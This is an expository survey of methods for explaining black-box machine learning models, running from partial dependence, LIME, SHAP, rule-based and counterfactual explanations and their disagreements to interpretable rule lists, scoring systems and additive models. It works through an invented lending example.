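*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows how wrong partial dependence plots can be when features are closely related. Apley fitted a large decision tree to 200 artificial cases in which two features, X₁ and X₂, were nearly equal and the true outcome was X₁ + X₂². The plot for X₁ was much too high at low values because it included combinations of low X₁ and high X₂, which never occurred in the data and for which the tree's predictions were too high. When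 neural networks were trained on 50 new datasets, many of the plots were too inaccurate to be useful.

A tempting fix is to average only over people who really have about 30 years in work. But those people are also older, so the plot would mix the effect of age with the effect of experience. Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), divides the feature's range into narrow bands with edges z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on. For each band k it computes

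average of b(zₖ, rᵢ) − b(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ), over the people whose real value lies in band k

and then adds these averages up from the lowest band. Someone with 2 years in work might be moved from 1 to 3 years, but never to 30. Since each person's age stays the same in both terms, its own contribution cancels out. The method is also cheaper: a partial dependence plot with 50 points needs 25 times as many queries.

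If a model multiplies two correlated features, the partial dependence plot for one of them can be flat while its ALE plot is curved, and Apley considers it unclear which plot is more meaningful. An examiner would have to plot the two features together.

ICE curves can at least show the problem if each curve has a dot at the person's real value, because long stretches without dots are extrapolation. But *Model Interpretation* (2018) points out that they do not show how severe the extrapolation is. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, report that the most common global scores of feature importance also rely on combinations of feature values far outside the training data, and that the versions designed to avoid this can make correlated features look much less important.

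Trepan has the same weakness. It draws each feature of an invented case separately, so some of its 15 questions could describe how a network treats people who can't exist.

### The same outputs for different reasons

When features are correlated, a surrogate can also match a model's decisions while relying on different features. Suppose that the lender's past applicants with low debt were exactly those who had lived at the same address for more than two years. The rule "approve if income is high and the stay is long" would then match the lender's decision on every past applicant. As with the data broker's hidden list, an applicant who trusted this explanation could wait two years without improving their chances.

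This is a serious objection to surrogates, and part of Rudin's case against using them in high-stakes decisions. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes how an owner can exploit the difference between a surrogate and the black box by presenting a surrogate that agrees closely with the black box but looks much fairer.

A tree fitted only to the past applicants cannot distinguish the two rules. Trepan would have a good chance of doing so because it draws features separately. It would produce an applicant with a long stay and high debt, and the lender's refusal would rule out the wrong explanation. The unusual combinations that distort a partial dependence plot are therefore useful for identifying which of two correlated features a model uses.

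A surrogate can match the model on every possible input and still leave out part of the model's mechanism. The two-question tree ignores the ten points for a long stay, so it would be wrong about one profile if the lender lowered its threshold to 60.

For some purposes, though, only the outputs matter. A regulator can check whether a system refuses a certain group by looking at its decisions, and Collier exposed the St George's program from its scores alone. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested how much an audit can find from outputs alone. They trained eight models on data from a stroke trial and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a known risk factor with its effect reversed. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 three times each, with access only to their predictions.

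It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Its surrogate formulas reproduced on average 97.6 percent of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9 percent for a more conventional surrogate. For two neural networks, Liu and Yang also gave it the internal weights, but the figure barely changed, from 94.7 to 95.1 percent.

The test suited a method based on queries, because every flaw changed the predictions by a sizeable amount. A script written with knowledge of the three kinds of flaw found all 24. Of the problems GPT-6 Astra reported in a checkable form, 15 percent were not in the model. Its surrogates were also not simple, with a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the conventional one. They were well suited to checking by computer, but few doctors could read one and understand the model.

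### Whether a second surrogate would look the same

If the lender's examiner allows only one question, "low debt?" and "high income?" tie, each matching the lender's model on 6 of 8 profiles. A few extra applicants of one type would break the tie, so the explanation could be debt one month and income the next even if the lender's model hasn't changed. With two questions, their order might still vary, but the decisions would be the same.

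*Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) found a similar pattern in trees that differed only in the random choices made during training. Better settings improved the agreement between the trees' predictions more than sixfold, but the trees' structures remained as different as before. The paper concludes that these structural differences need no repair, because the recommendations based on the trees were more consistent. That is reasonable for trees used to make recommendations, as these were, but less reassuring for a surrogate, because people read its structure as the explanation.

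Surrogates that closely match the same image classifier can rely on different features, and how much they differ varies from case to case. In *AtomEx* (2026), three surrogates trained with different random choices matched the classifier's answers about beagles with a fidelity of 98.8 to 99.5 percent, after balancing for how common each answer was. One treated the muzzle as a separate part, another did not, and the third counted specks of grass as evidence for a beagle. For school buses, the three surrogates divided the picture in nearly the same way.

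A simpler model can be stable even when its fidelity to the black box is only moderate. *φ-Table* (2025) fitted simple weighted formulas to black boxes, repeating the process 20 times on each dataset. Fidelity was moderate for both aircraft wing noise and Californian house prices, but the weights were stable for wing noise and less stable for house prices than for any other dataset. The paper recommends reporting both fidelity and stability.

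More rules can make a surrogate more stable. On a scale of 1 to 5 for stability, Sovrano and colleagues gave decision trees 1, RuleFit, which combines rules from many trees, 3, and partial dependence plots 4. But RuleFit scored lower than a single tree for brevity. These ratings are expert judgments, so an examiner studying a particular black box would learn more by fitting the surrogate to several samples and counting how often each question recurs.

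## Explaining a single decision

Someone who has been refused a loan needs to know why their own application failed, and doesn't need a surrogate for the lender's whole model. In the invented lender example, the applicant has a high income, debt that is not low and a long stay at one address (I = 1, D = 0, A = 1), and scored 60 when approval needs 65. Weighted linear fits, Shapley values, local rules and counterfactuals are the four main families of methods for explaining such a decision. All four can work by running the black box on altered versions of the case. They can produce quite different reasons for this refusal, even though the lender's formula is short and every query returns an exact score.

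### LIME's weighted linear fit

LIME is the tool that Ribeiro and colleagues tried on the husky classifier. Its main assumption, set out in *Why Should I Trust You?*, is that even a complicated model behaves roughly like a linear formula close to any one case. LIME divides the case into pieces that a person can recognize, such as words in a text or patches of a photograph. It removes random sets of pieces, collects the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a linear formula g to those outputs. Copies closer to the original count for more. The fit minimizes

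Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the model's score, x is the case, z is an altered copy, D is the distance between x and z, and σ sets the width of the neighborhood. To keep the explanation short, the user chooses a maximum number of features, K. LIME selects K features with lasso, a form of regression that drops weak features, and then refits the formula using only the selected features.

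The loan model has eight profiles, so we can query all of them instead of a random sample. We assume that each changed feature multiplies a profile's weight by the same fraction, which follows from the formula for π if D² is the number of changed features.

| Weight multiplied by | Fitted formula | Fitted score for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | 15 + 40I + 30D + 10A | 65 |
| 1/2 | 15.6 + 36.7I + 33.3D + 10A | 62.2 |
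| 1/4 | 16.8 + 34I + 36D + 10A | 60.8 |

The unweighted fit gives the applicant 65, which is a pass, though the lender refused them. When each change halves the weight, the fit gives 62.2 and correctly implies a refusal. Income is still the largest term in that formula, but debt overtakes it once each change cuts the weight to less than a third of its previous value. The choice of σ can therefore change which feature comes first in the explanation, and nothing in the loan model determines what σ should be.

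The explanation also depends on whether we explain the score or the decision. If we fit the lender's yes-or-no answers instead (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), again halving the weights, the formula becomes −0.22 + 0.33I + 0.67D. The address drops out of the formula, and debt counts twice as much as income.

*Why Should I Trust You?* acknowledges two limits of LIME. If a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches will explain the label, because the tone covers the whole picture. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no linear formula that is faithful to it. LIME can at least measure how well its formula fits the altered copies and show this to the user.

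### Shapley values

LIME's fitted score for the applicant did not equal the real one in any of the three rows. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted attributions that add up exactly. Their method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features, and they divide the gap between the applicant's score and some reference score:

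φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The function v(S) is the score we would expect if we knew only the features in S. An easier way to get the same result is to reveal the features one at a time, note how much each changes the expected score, and average those changes over all possible orders.

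The reference is 55, the average score of the eight profiles. If we reveal the high income first, the expected score rises to 75, a gain of 20. If we reveal the debt first, the expected score drops to 40, and revealing the income then raises it to 55, a gain of 15. The average gain from income is 17.5. The same method gives debt a value of −17.5. The long stay adds 5 in any order, so the three values add up to 5, the difference between the applicant's score of 60 and the reference.

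A different reference changes the values completely.

| Reference | Reference score | Income | Debt | Address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No high income, debt not low, short stay (000) | 20 | +30 | 0 | +10 |
| High income, low debt, long stay (111) | 100 | 0 | −40 | 0 |
| Average of all eight profiles | 55 | +17.5 | −17.5 | +5 |

All three rows are correct Shapley values. Debt's value is zero in the first row because the reference profile doesn't have low debt either, so debt can't account for any difference between the two profiles.

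Lundberg and Lee proved that only one linear attribution has all three of the following properties. Local accuracy means that the attributions and the reference score add up to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's attribution does not fall. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem, which is often cited as a reason to prefer SHAP, applies only once somebody has fixed v. Each of the three rows of the table uses a different v, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing among them.

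The result also depends on how we treat the features outside S. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output among people who share the known features, but they usually simplify the calculation by assuming that the features are independent. This assumption can change the answer. Suppose again that low debt always goes with a long stay among the lender's applicants, and that the four remaining profiles are equally common. We want to explain the decision, not the score, for a refused applicant with a high income, debt that is not low and a short stay. Under the first definition, a short stay reveals that the debt isn't low, so address and debt each get −16.7 percentage points. If we treat the features as independent, address gets zero. An auditor who wants to know what the formula uses should prefer the second result, because the address never changes a decision.

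An exact calculation needs v for every subset of features, and each added feature doubles the number of subsets. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, samples subsets and fits a linear formula much as LIME does, but with the weight

π(S) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten features, a subset of one or nine features weighs 70 times as much as a subset of five. LIME's weights simply fall with distance, while these are largest at both ends, for nearly empty and nearly full subsets.

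### Local rules: Anchors and LORE

Linear attributions don't tell the applicant how far they apply to other people. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced them with if-then rules that are meant to be locally sufficient for the decision. As long as the rule's conditions hold, changes to the other features should almost never alter the result. Two quantities describe a rule:

precision = share of the cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision as x

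coverage = share of all cases that satisfy the rule

The algorithm builds short rules by adding conditions, and it estimates each rule's precision by sampling altered cases. It concentrates its queries where they best distinguish the leading rules, and it searches for a rule that is precise enough with high probability.

Three one-condition rules cover the refused applicant. "High income, so refuse" has a precision of 50 percent, because the lender approves two of the four profiles with high incomes. "Long stay, so refuse" has a precision of 75 percent, no better than a rule with no conditions. Anchors would return "Debt not low, so refuse", which is right for all four profiles it covers, giving it 100 percent precision and 50 percent coverage.

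Coverage and precision originally described people's predictions. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner by the same three researchers, coverage is how often people think they can predict the model's behavior, and precision is how accurate they are when they try. It is fairly clear when a rule applies, whereas someone who reads "income 36.7, debt 33.3" has to guess whether those numbers hold for a neighbor. But the Alan Turing Institute lists several drawbacks of Anchors: it has to cut continuous features such as income into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds, it needs extensive sampling, and it may find no suitable rule when the model is very complex.

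Guidotti and colleagues described their own rule-based method, LORE, in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018). LORE fits a small decision tree around the case x. It generates training cases for the tree with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates copies of x over ten generations and keeps the fittest. One population consists of cases that resemble x and get the same decision, and another of cases that resemble x but get a different one. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the result as a balanced neighborhood, which gives the tree enough examples of both decisions, whereas purely random changes might produce hardly any approvals.

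LORE then extracts a rule from the path that x follows through the tree, and counterfactual rules from nearby paths that end in the other decision. For the refused applicant, a tree that starts with debt gives the rule "debt not low, so refuse" and the counterfactual "high income and low debt, so approve". If the tree happened to start with income, the rule would become "high income and debt not low, so refuse". That is still true, but the applicant could easily think that their high income had counted against them.

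The Pisa group compared the outputs of these methods in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) and found LIME's harder to follow than the rules from Anchors or LORE. Because the group had designed LORE and judged the examples themselves, this is weak evidence of what other readers would find easier to follow.

### Counterfactuals

LORE's second rule already tells the applicant what would have to be different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people only that part. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or change a future one, partly with European data protection law in mind. The search looks for an altered case x′ that minimizes

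λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output, d is the distance from the real case, and a larger λ puts more weight on reaching y′. The lender approves only two profiles. One differs from the applicant's in debt alone, and the other also has a shorter stay. The nearest is the first, so the explanation is "with low debt, the lender would have approved the loan". The lender can say this without revealing its formula.

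One counterfactual may describe a change that the person cannot make. Mothilal and colleagues therefore designed DiCE to return several different ones, in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019). For k suggestions c₁ to cₖ, *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) writes out what DiCE minimizes:

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

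The first term penalizes suggestions that miss the desired outcome y, the second penalizes large changes, and the third rewards suggestions that differ from each other. The third term measures diversity as the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + distance between two suggestions). The determinant is zero for two identical suggestions and 0.75 for two that differ in one feature.

If we ask DiCE for two suggestions for the refused applicant, the only possible pair is "get low debt" and "get low debt and move house". Moving doesn't help the applicant, but the pair scores well on diversity. Larger models usually have more routes to approval, though DiCE may not find valid ones. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), at least 96 percent of DiCE's suggestions changed the decision on three datasets about incomes and loans. On hospital triage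 data, the share ranged from 68 to 99 percent, depending on the test.

A counterfactual of this kind describes only how the model behaves. Suppose the applicant has a high income from renting out a second property, and sells the property to pay off the mortgage. Their debt is now low, but so is their income, and with a long stay they score 50. The counterfactual was true of the formula, which lets debt change while everything else stays fixed, but the applicant could not lower their debt without also lowering their income.

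These methods give several correct explanations of the same refusal. The linear fit describes how the score varies around the applicant, and Shapley values divide the difference between the applicant's score and a chosen reference score among the features. The rule gives a condition that guarantees refusal, while the counterfactual gives a change that leads to approval. "Debt contributed 0" and "lower debt would have got you the loan" are both true, despite sounding contradictory, because the first compares the applicant with someone whose debt isn't low either. Zhong observes that explanation techniques draw on different evidence and answer different questions. A person who receives only one explanation usually isn't told which question it answers.

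### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies about using several explanation methods on one prediction. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often run into disagreements between methods. One described a refused loan where one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against. Twenty-four thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

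The researchers turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features that both explanations put in their top k) / k

For the refused applicant, LIME with halved weights ranks income and debt as the top two features, while Shapley values against the 000 profile rank income and address. Only income appears in both, so the agreement for k = 2 is 1/2.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly. They used two tables of data, a set of news articles, and a set of photographs. For a neural network that predicted the COMPAS risk group of criminal defendants from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. On the news articles, most pairs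 gave the same rank to fewer than 10 percent of the top 11 words. On the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

Random sampling is not the main cause of these disagreements. For the tables and articles, the researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, and for the COMPAS data they calculated exact Shapley values from all 128 subsets of features.

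But much of the disagreement follows from the definitions. If a model adds up its features with weights wᵢ, its gradient for a feature is wᵢ, while the feature's SHAP value, if the features are independent, is wᵢ times the gap between the person's value and the average. When an applicant is average on the most heavily weighted feature, gradients rank that feature first and SHAP gives it zero, and neither method is wrong. The COMPAS results fit this. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the case. Gradients multiplied by the feature's value agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference to the case. Methods from different groups consistently disagreed. The study is therefore good evidence that the methods aren't interchangeable, but much weaker evidence that they misdescribe models.

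Krishna and colleagues also found good evidence that people who use these methods lack a principled way to choose between them. They showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67 percent of the disagreements where it appeared, and a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date rather than the explanation itself. The most quoted result, that 86 percent either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements, comes from a question that only 14 people answered.

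One response is to reduce the disagreement between explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something a developer can control while training the model. This could make a model easier to describe. However, two explanations can agree and both be wrong for the user's purpose, so agreement alone is not enough reason to trust them.

### Explanations that change from run to run

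Some methods can also explain the same decision differently each time they are run. LIME alters copies of the input at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting its formula involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. In the loan model, suppose LIME queries the applicant's own profile and only three others, and fits a formula with four unknowns. If the three are the profiles with one feature changed, the formula gives 40 for debt and 30 for income. Suppose the next run draws a profile with low debt, a long stay and no high income (I = 0, D = 1, A = 1) in place of the one with low debt and a high income. The formula now gives 20 for debt and still 30 for income. Both formulas fit their four profiles perfectly, but the top feature changes from debt to income.

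More queries solve this problem for the loan model, which has only eight possible profiles. With thousands of words or pixels, there are too many combinations to query them all. *Why Should I Trust You?* called LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because distant copies get little weight, and reported that 5,000 samples for a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. But in a later review, Sovrano and colleagues gave LIME, Anchors and DiCE only 1 out of 5 for stability, and gave SHAP 4. They started with ratings from ChatGPT and revised every one against the literature.

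Even when individual counterfactuals are unstable, a summary of many may be more dependable. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* derived feature importance scores from DiCE's counterfactuals and varied how strongly DiCE favored diversity. The scores from different settings had correlations above 0.96 on all four datasets. The experiment compared different settings, not repeated runs, so it supports this conclusion only indirectly.

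Explanations can also become unstable when a developer retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Suppose, as before, that low debt and a long stay at one address always went together among past applicants. Training could produce a model that relies on debt or an equally accurate one that relies on the address. A faithful ranking has to put debt first for one model and address first for the other, but a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both, and a complete ranking can't leave the two features tied. Giving up completeness and declaring a tie would often be the most honest option. A lender that retrains every month could then avoid giving similar applicants different explanations.

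### What attributions provably cannot show

The applicant will probably want to use an explanation to work out what to change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can't be relied on for this. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over the reference cases. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

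Suppose two lenders score people only on income. An applicant scores 60 with both, and the average score is 50 with both, so by completeness SHAP must attribute +10 to income in each case. But near this applicant's income, one lender's score might rise with income while the other's falls. The applicant would then need a higher income to raise the first score and a lower income to raise the second, even though the attributions are the same. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs of models exist for any local behaviors a user might want to tell apart, provided that the features are continuous, some reference cases lie far enough from the applicant, and the model is flexible enough. Ordinary neural networks usually meet these conditions.

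They state the result in terms of a test that looks only at the attribution and decides between two hypotheses, such as "raising income helps" and "raising income hurts". Its sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of being right under each hypothesis, for the least favorable model. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gets 0.5 for both and so does just as well.

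This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they moved one feature at a time within 10 percent of its range and checked whether attributions had predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments, both on which way to change a feature and on whether the model was sensitive to it. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

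Defenders of SHAP can reply that its values, by definition, account for a difference from a reference, and that the experiment instead used their sign and size to predict the effect of a small change. This is a fair defense of the mathematics, but people do use the values that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's overall result. The loan model falls outside the theorem because its features are yes-or-no, but its SHAP values can be misread in the same way. Against the 000 profile, debt gets a value of exactly zero, even though changing the debt would have got the applicant the loan.

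As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly about the change in question. Suppose a model's output can change by at most 1 for each unit of change in a feature, and we want to know whether a change of up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random queries would detect such an effect about 92 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, they estimate roughly 20,000 queries, which is slow but often feasible.

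### Conflicting measures of faithfulness

Measuring which explanation is most faithful to the model may not settle disagreements between explanations, because the measures also disagree, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They examine three measures in detail. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the changes in output that the attributions predict and the changes that occur. The other two measures use only the features an explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency is how far the output falls when we keep only those features, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls when we remove them. Low scores are better for infidelity and sufficiency, and high scores are better for comprehensiveness.

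Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features that outputs 20 for the case they explain. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then scored three explanations, using each one's top two features for the last two measures.

| Explanation (values for the four features) | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
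|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is the best on one measure. The first gives the exact effect of removing each feature by itself, but its top two features alone produce an output of only 1. The third gets the individual effects wrong, but removing its top two features lowers the output the most. This conflict arises even though adding a feature never lowers the model's output. It occurs because some features matter more in some combinations than in others, and most useful black boxes have many such features.

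They then analyze eight measures from the literature, which fall into three groups: those that check whether attributions predict changes in the output, those that check whether the output depends on the features named, and those that check whether those features are enough to support it. Sovrano and colleagues gave exact SHAP values the highest score for including every feature that matters and no others. That score is correct for the refused applicant if a feature "matters" when it accounts for the difference from the reference. It is wrong for the 000 profile if a feature "matters" when it could change the decision.

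### Fixing the question first

Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is true, but that a list of features and numbers leaves that claim unspecified. "Debt, 40" might mean that the decision depends on debt, that debt is enough to produce it, or that changing the debt would move the score by 40. Once someone specifies the claim, the comparison cases and how to combine the results, the explanation is either true or false. On this view, methods that disagree may all be legitimate, and a developer should choose the question before the method.

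The loan example supports this. Suppose the question is "why did the lender refuse me instead of approving me?" The reference should then be an approved profile. There are two, and Shapley values give debt −40 against either one. LIME should fit the decisions rather than the scores, and it then gives debt twice the weight of income. Anchors returns "debt not low, so refuse", and the counterfactual is that low debt would have led to approval. All four methods now point to debt, but before we specified the question, two of them could put income first.

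Fixing the question an explanation should answer does not remove every disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo for choosing the reasons that American lenders must give when they refuse credit. The procedure calculates Shapley values against an approved profile and reports the largest. In a hypothetical case, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the credit-use figure was an error in the applicant's file, they would have no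 reason from the notice to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. Suppose another of the invented lender's applicants has a long stay but neither a high income nor low debt. They score 30, and would score 50 with low debt or 60 with a high income. Neither change alone would get them the loan, so the ranking would give no reason for the refusal. Shapley values for the decision, measured against the 111 profile, attribute the refusal equally to income and debt. A counterfactual explanation would show that the applicant needs both changes. That is the most useful answer for someone planning to apply again, but someone looking for a mistake in their file would be better served by a list of every factor that counted against them.

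## Models understandable by design and the question of lost accuracy

The invented lender could replace its formula with the rule "approve if income is high and debt is low" and print it on the application form. It would then not have to choose among explanations, and refused applicants could check the decision themselves. Rudin thinks courts, hospitals and lenders should generally use models that people can follow without a separate explanation. Whether this is good advice depends largely on how much accuracy such models lose.

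### Rule lists and scoring systems

A rule list is a series of if-then rules, read from the top until one applies. Rudin gives an example that the program CORELS learned from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else.

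CORELS looks for the rule list f that minimizes

(1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ] + λ × size(f)

As with surrogate trees, λ is the penalty for added size, here for each additional rule, but the first term now measures errors against the actual outcomes. Suppose that on the lender's old loans the best list with one rule is wrong 12 percent of the time, the best with two rules 9 percent, and the best with three 8.5 percent. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 0.13, 0.11 and 0.115, so the lender gets two rules. If λ is 0.002, adding the third rule lowers the total, so the lender gets three.

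Finding the best rule list is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous. Older decision-tree algorithms choose one question at a time and don't revisit earlier choices, and Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. CORELS uses theorems to discard huge groups of lists without examining them, and it found the best possible list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

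A scoring system adds and subtracts small whole numbers. The program RiskSLIM chooses the points bⱼ, which must be whole numbers from −10 to 10, by minimizing

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of non-zero bⱼ)

where yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The first term penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. One of its scores, for arrest within three years of release, gives a point for two or more prior arrests and a point for being 18 to 24, and takes one away from people of 40 or over. Two other items can each add a point. A score of 0 means a risk of 26.9 percent, 1 means 50 percent and 2 means 73.1 percent. These figures fit the formula 1/(1 + e^(1 − score)), so each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

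### Additive models

A generalized additive model draws a separate curve for each feature and adds up the heights:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is the logarithm of the odds. The curves describe the model completely, whereas a partial dependence plot shows only a black box's average predictions.

A purely additive model can't give low debt a larger effect for people with high incomes. LIME's unweighted fit is the closest purely additive model to the lender's formula, and it wrongly approves the refused applicant. Adding a term that depends on both income and debt fixes this. Additive models that include terms for selected pairs of features are often called GA²Ms.

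The best-known program for building them is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. It learns its curves by cyclic gradient boosting, as *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) describes. The program takes the features in turn, fits a small decision tree on each feature alone to the remaining error, and adds a fraction of the result to the model. After many rounds, the trees for income add up to one income curve. The program then adds the pairs of features that most reduce the remaining error. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, points out that this step can miss two features that predict nothing separately but a lot together.

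### Pneumonia and the asthma rule

The standard argument for additive models comes from a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A rule learner found that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. But a hospital that followed the rule would have sent patients with asthma home.

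The project's most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86. Logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, scored 0.77. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5. The researchers rejected the network despite its accuracy because it had probably learned the asthma pattern too and might have learned others that nobody had noticed.

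In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the pneumonia data on 14,199 patients. Their additive model with pairwise interactions reached an AUC of 0.858, slightly above boosted trees at 0.849 and a random forest at 0.846. It had also learned that asthma lowers the predicted risk of death, but this time doctors could see the pattern as a separate term and remove it.

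Testing would not have caught the problem, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care. Removing the asthma term would therefore probably lower the measured accuracy while making the model safer to use. A partial dependence plot of the neural network might also have shown the asthma effect, if somebody had thought to plot it and the effect had not been mixed with the effects of other features.

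### Rudin's argument

Rudin first argues that a separate explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful to it. If the explanation computed exactly what the black box computes, the black box would be unnecessary. She adds that if an explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, so people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

This argument is persuasive for surrogates of a whole model, but less so for statements about one decision. "The lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's debt had been low" can be completely true, even though a lender couldn't use it alone to decide other applications. An examiner can also find many of the bad explanations by giving the surrogate and the black box the same case and comparing their answers, though this won't reveal a surrogate that reaches the same answer for a different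 reason.

Some of her reasons for preferring simple models are unrelated to fidelity. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks have an independent 1 percent chance of mistyping each one, about 73 percent of defendants will have at least one error in their file (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and judges who can't see the formula may not know that they have to consider that seriousness themselves.

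Her next premise is that simple models are often just as accurate as complex ones. She limits this to structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of previous arrests. She calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and criticizes a well-known diagram of it from the American defense research agency DARPA because it was not based on data.

Rudin concludes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A later review, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), describes this as placing the burden of proof on the organization, which must show that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. This is almost impossible, because no one can search every kind of interpretable model. Rudin's weaker proposal, that organizations report how accurate interpretable methods were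 on the same task, is much more practical and would also let everyone see the size of the trade-off.

### Evidence from courts and credit

Rudin reports that the three-rule CORELS list and COMPAS have similar false positive and false negative rates in Broward County. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) tests an even simpler formula that uses only age and number of previous convictions. It correctly classified 66.8 percent of defendants, compared with 65.4 percent for COMPAS. A more flexible model with seven features got 65.2 percent, so complexity didn't seem to help here.

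This is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about complex models in general. Experts designed COMPAS by hand from surveys, and Rudin notes that it would count as interpretable if its owner published it.

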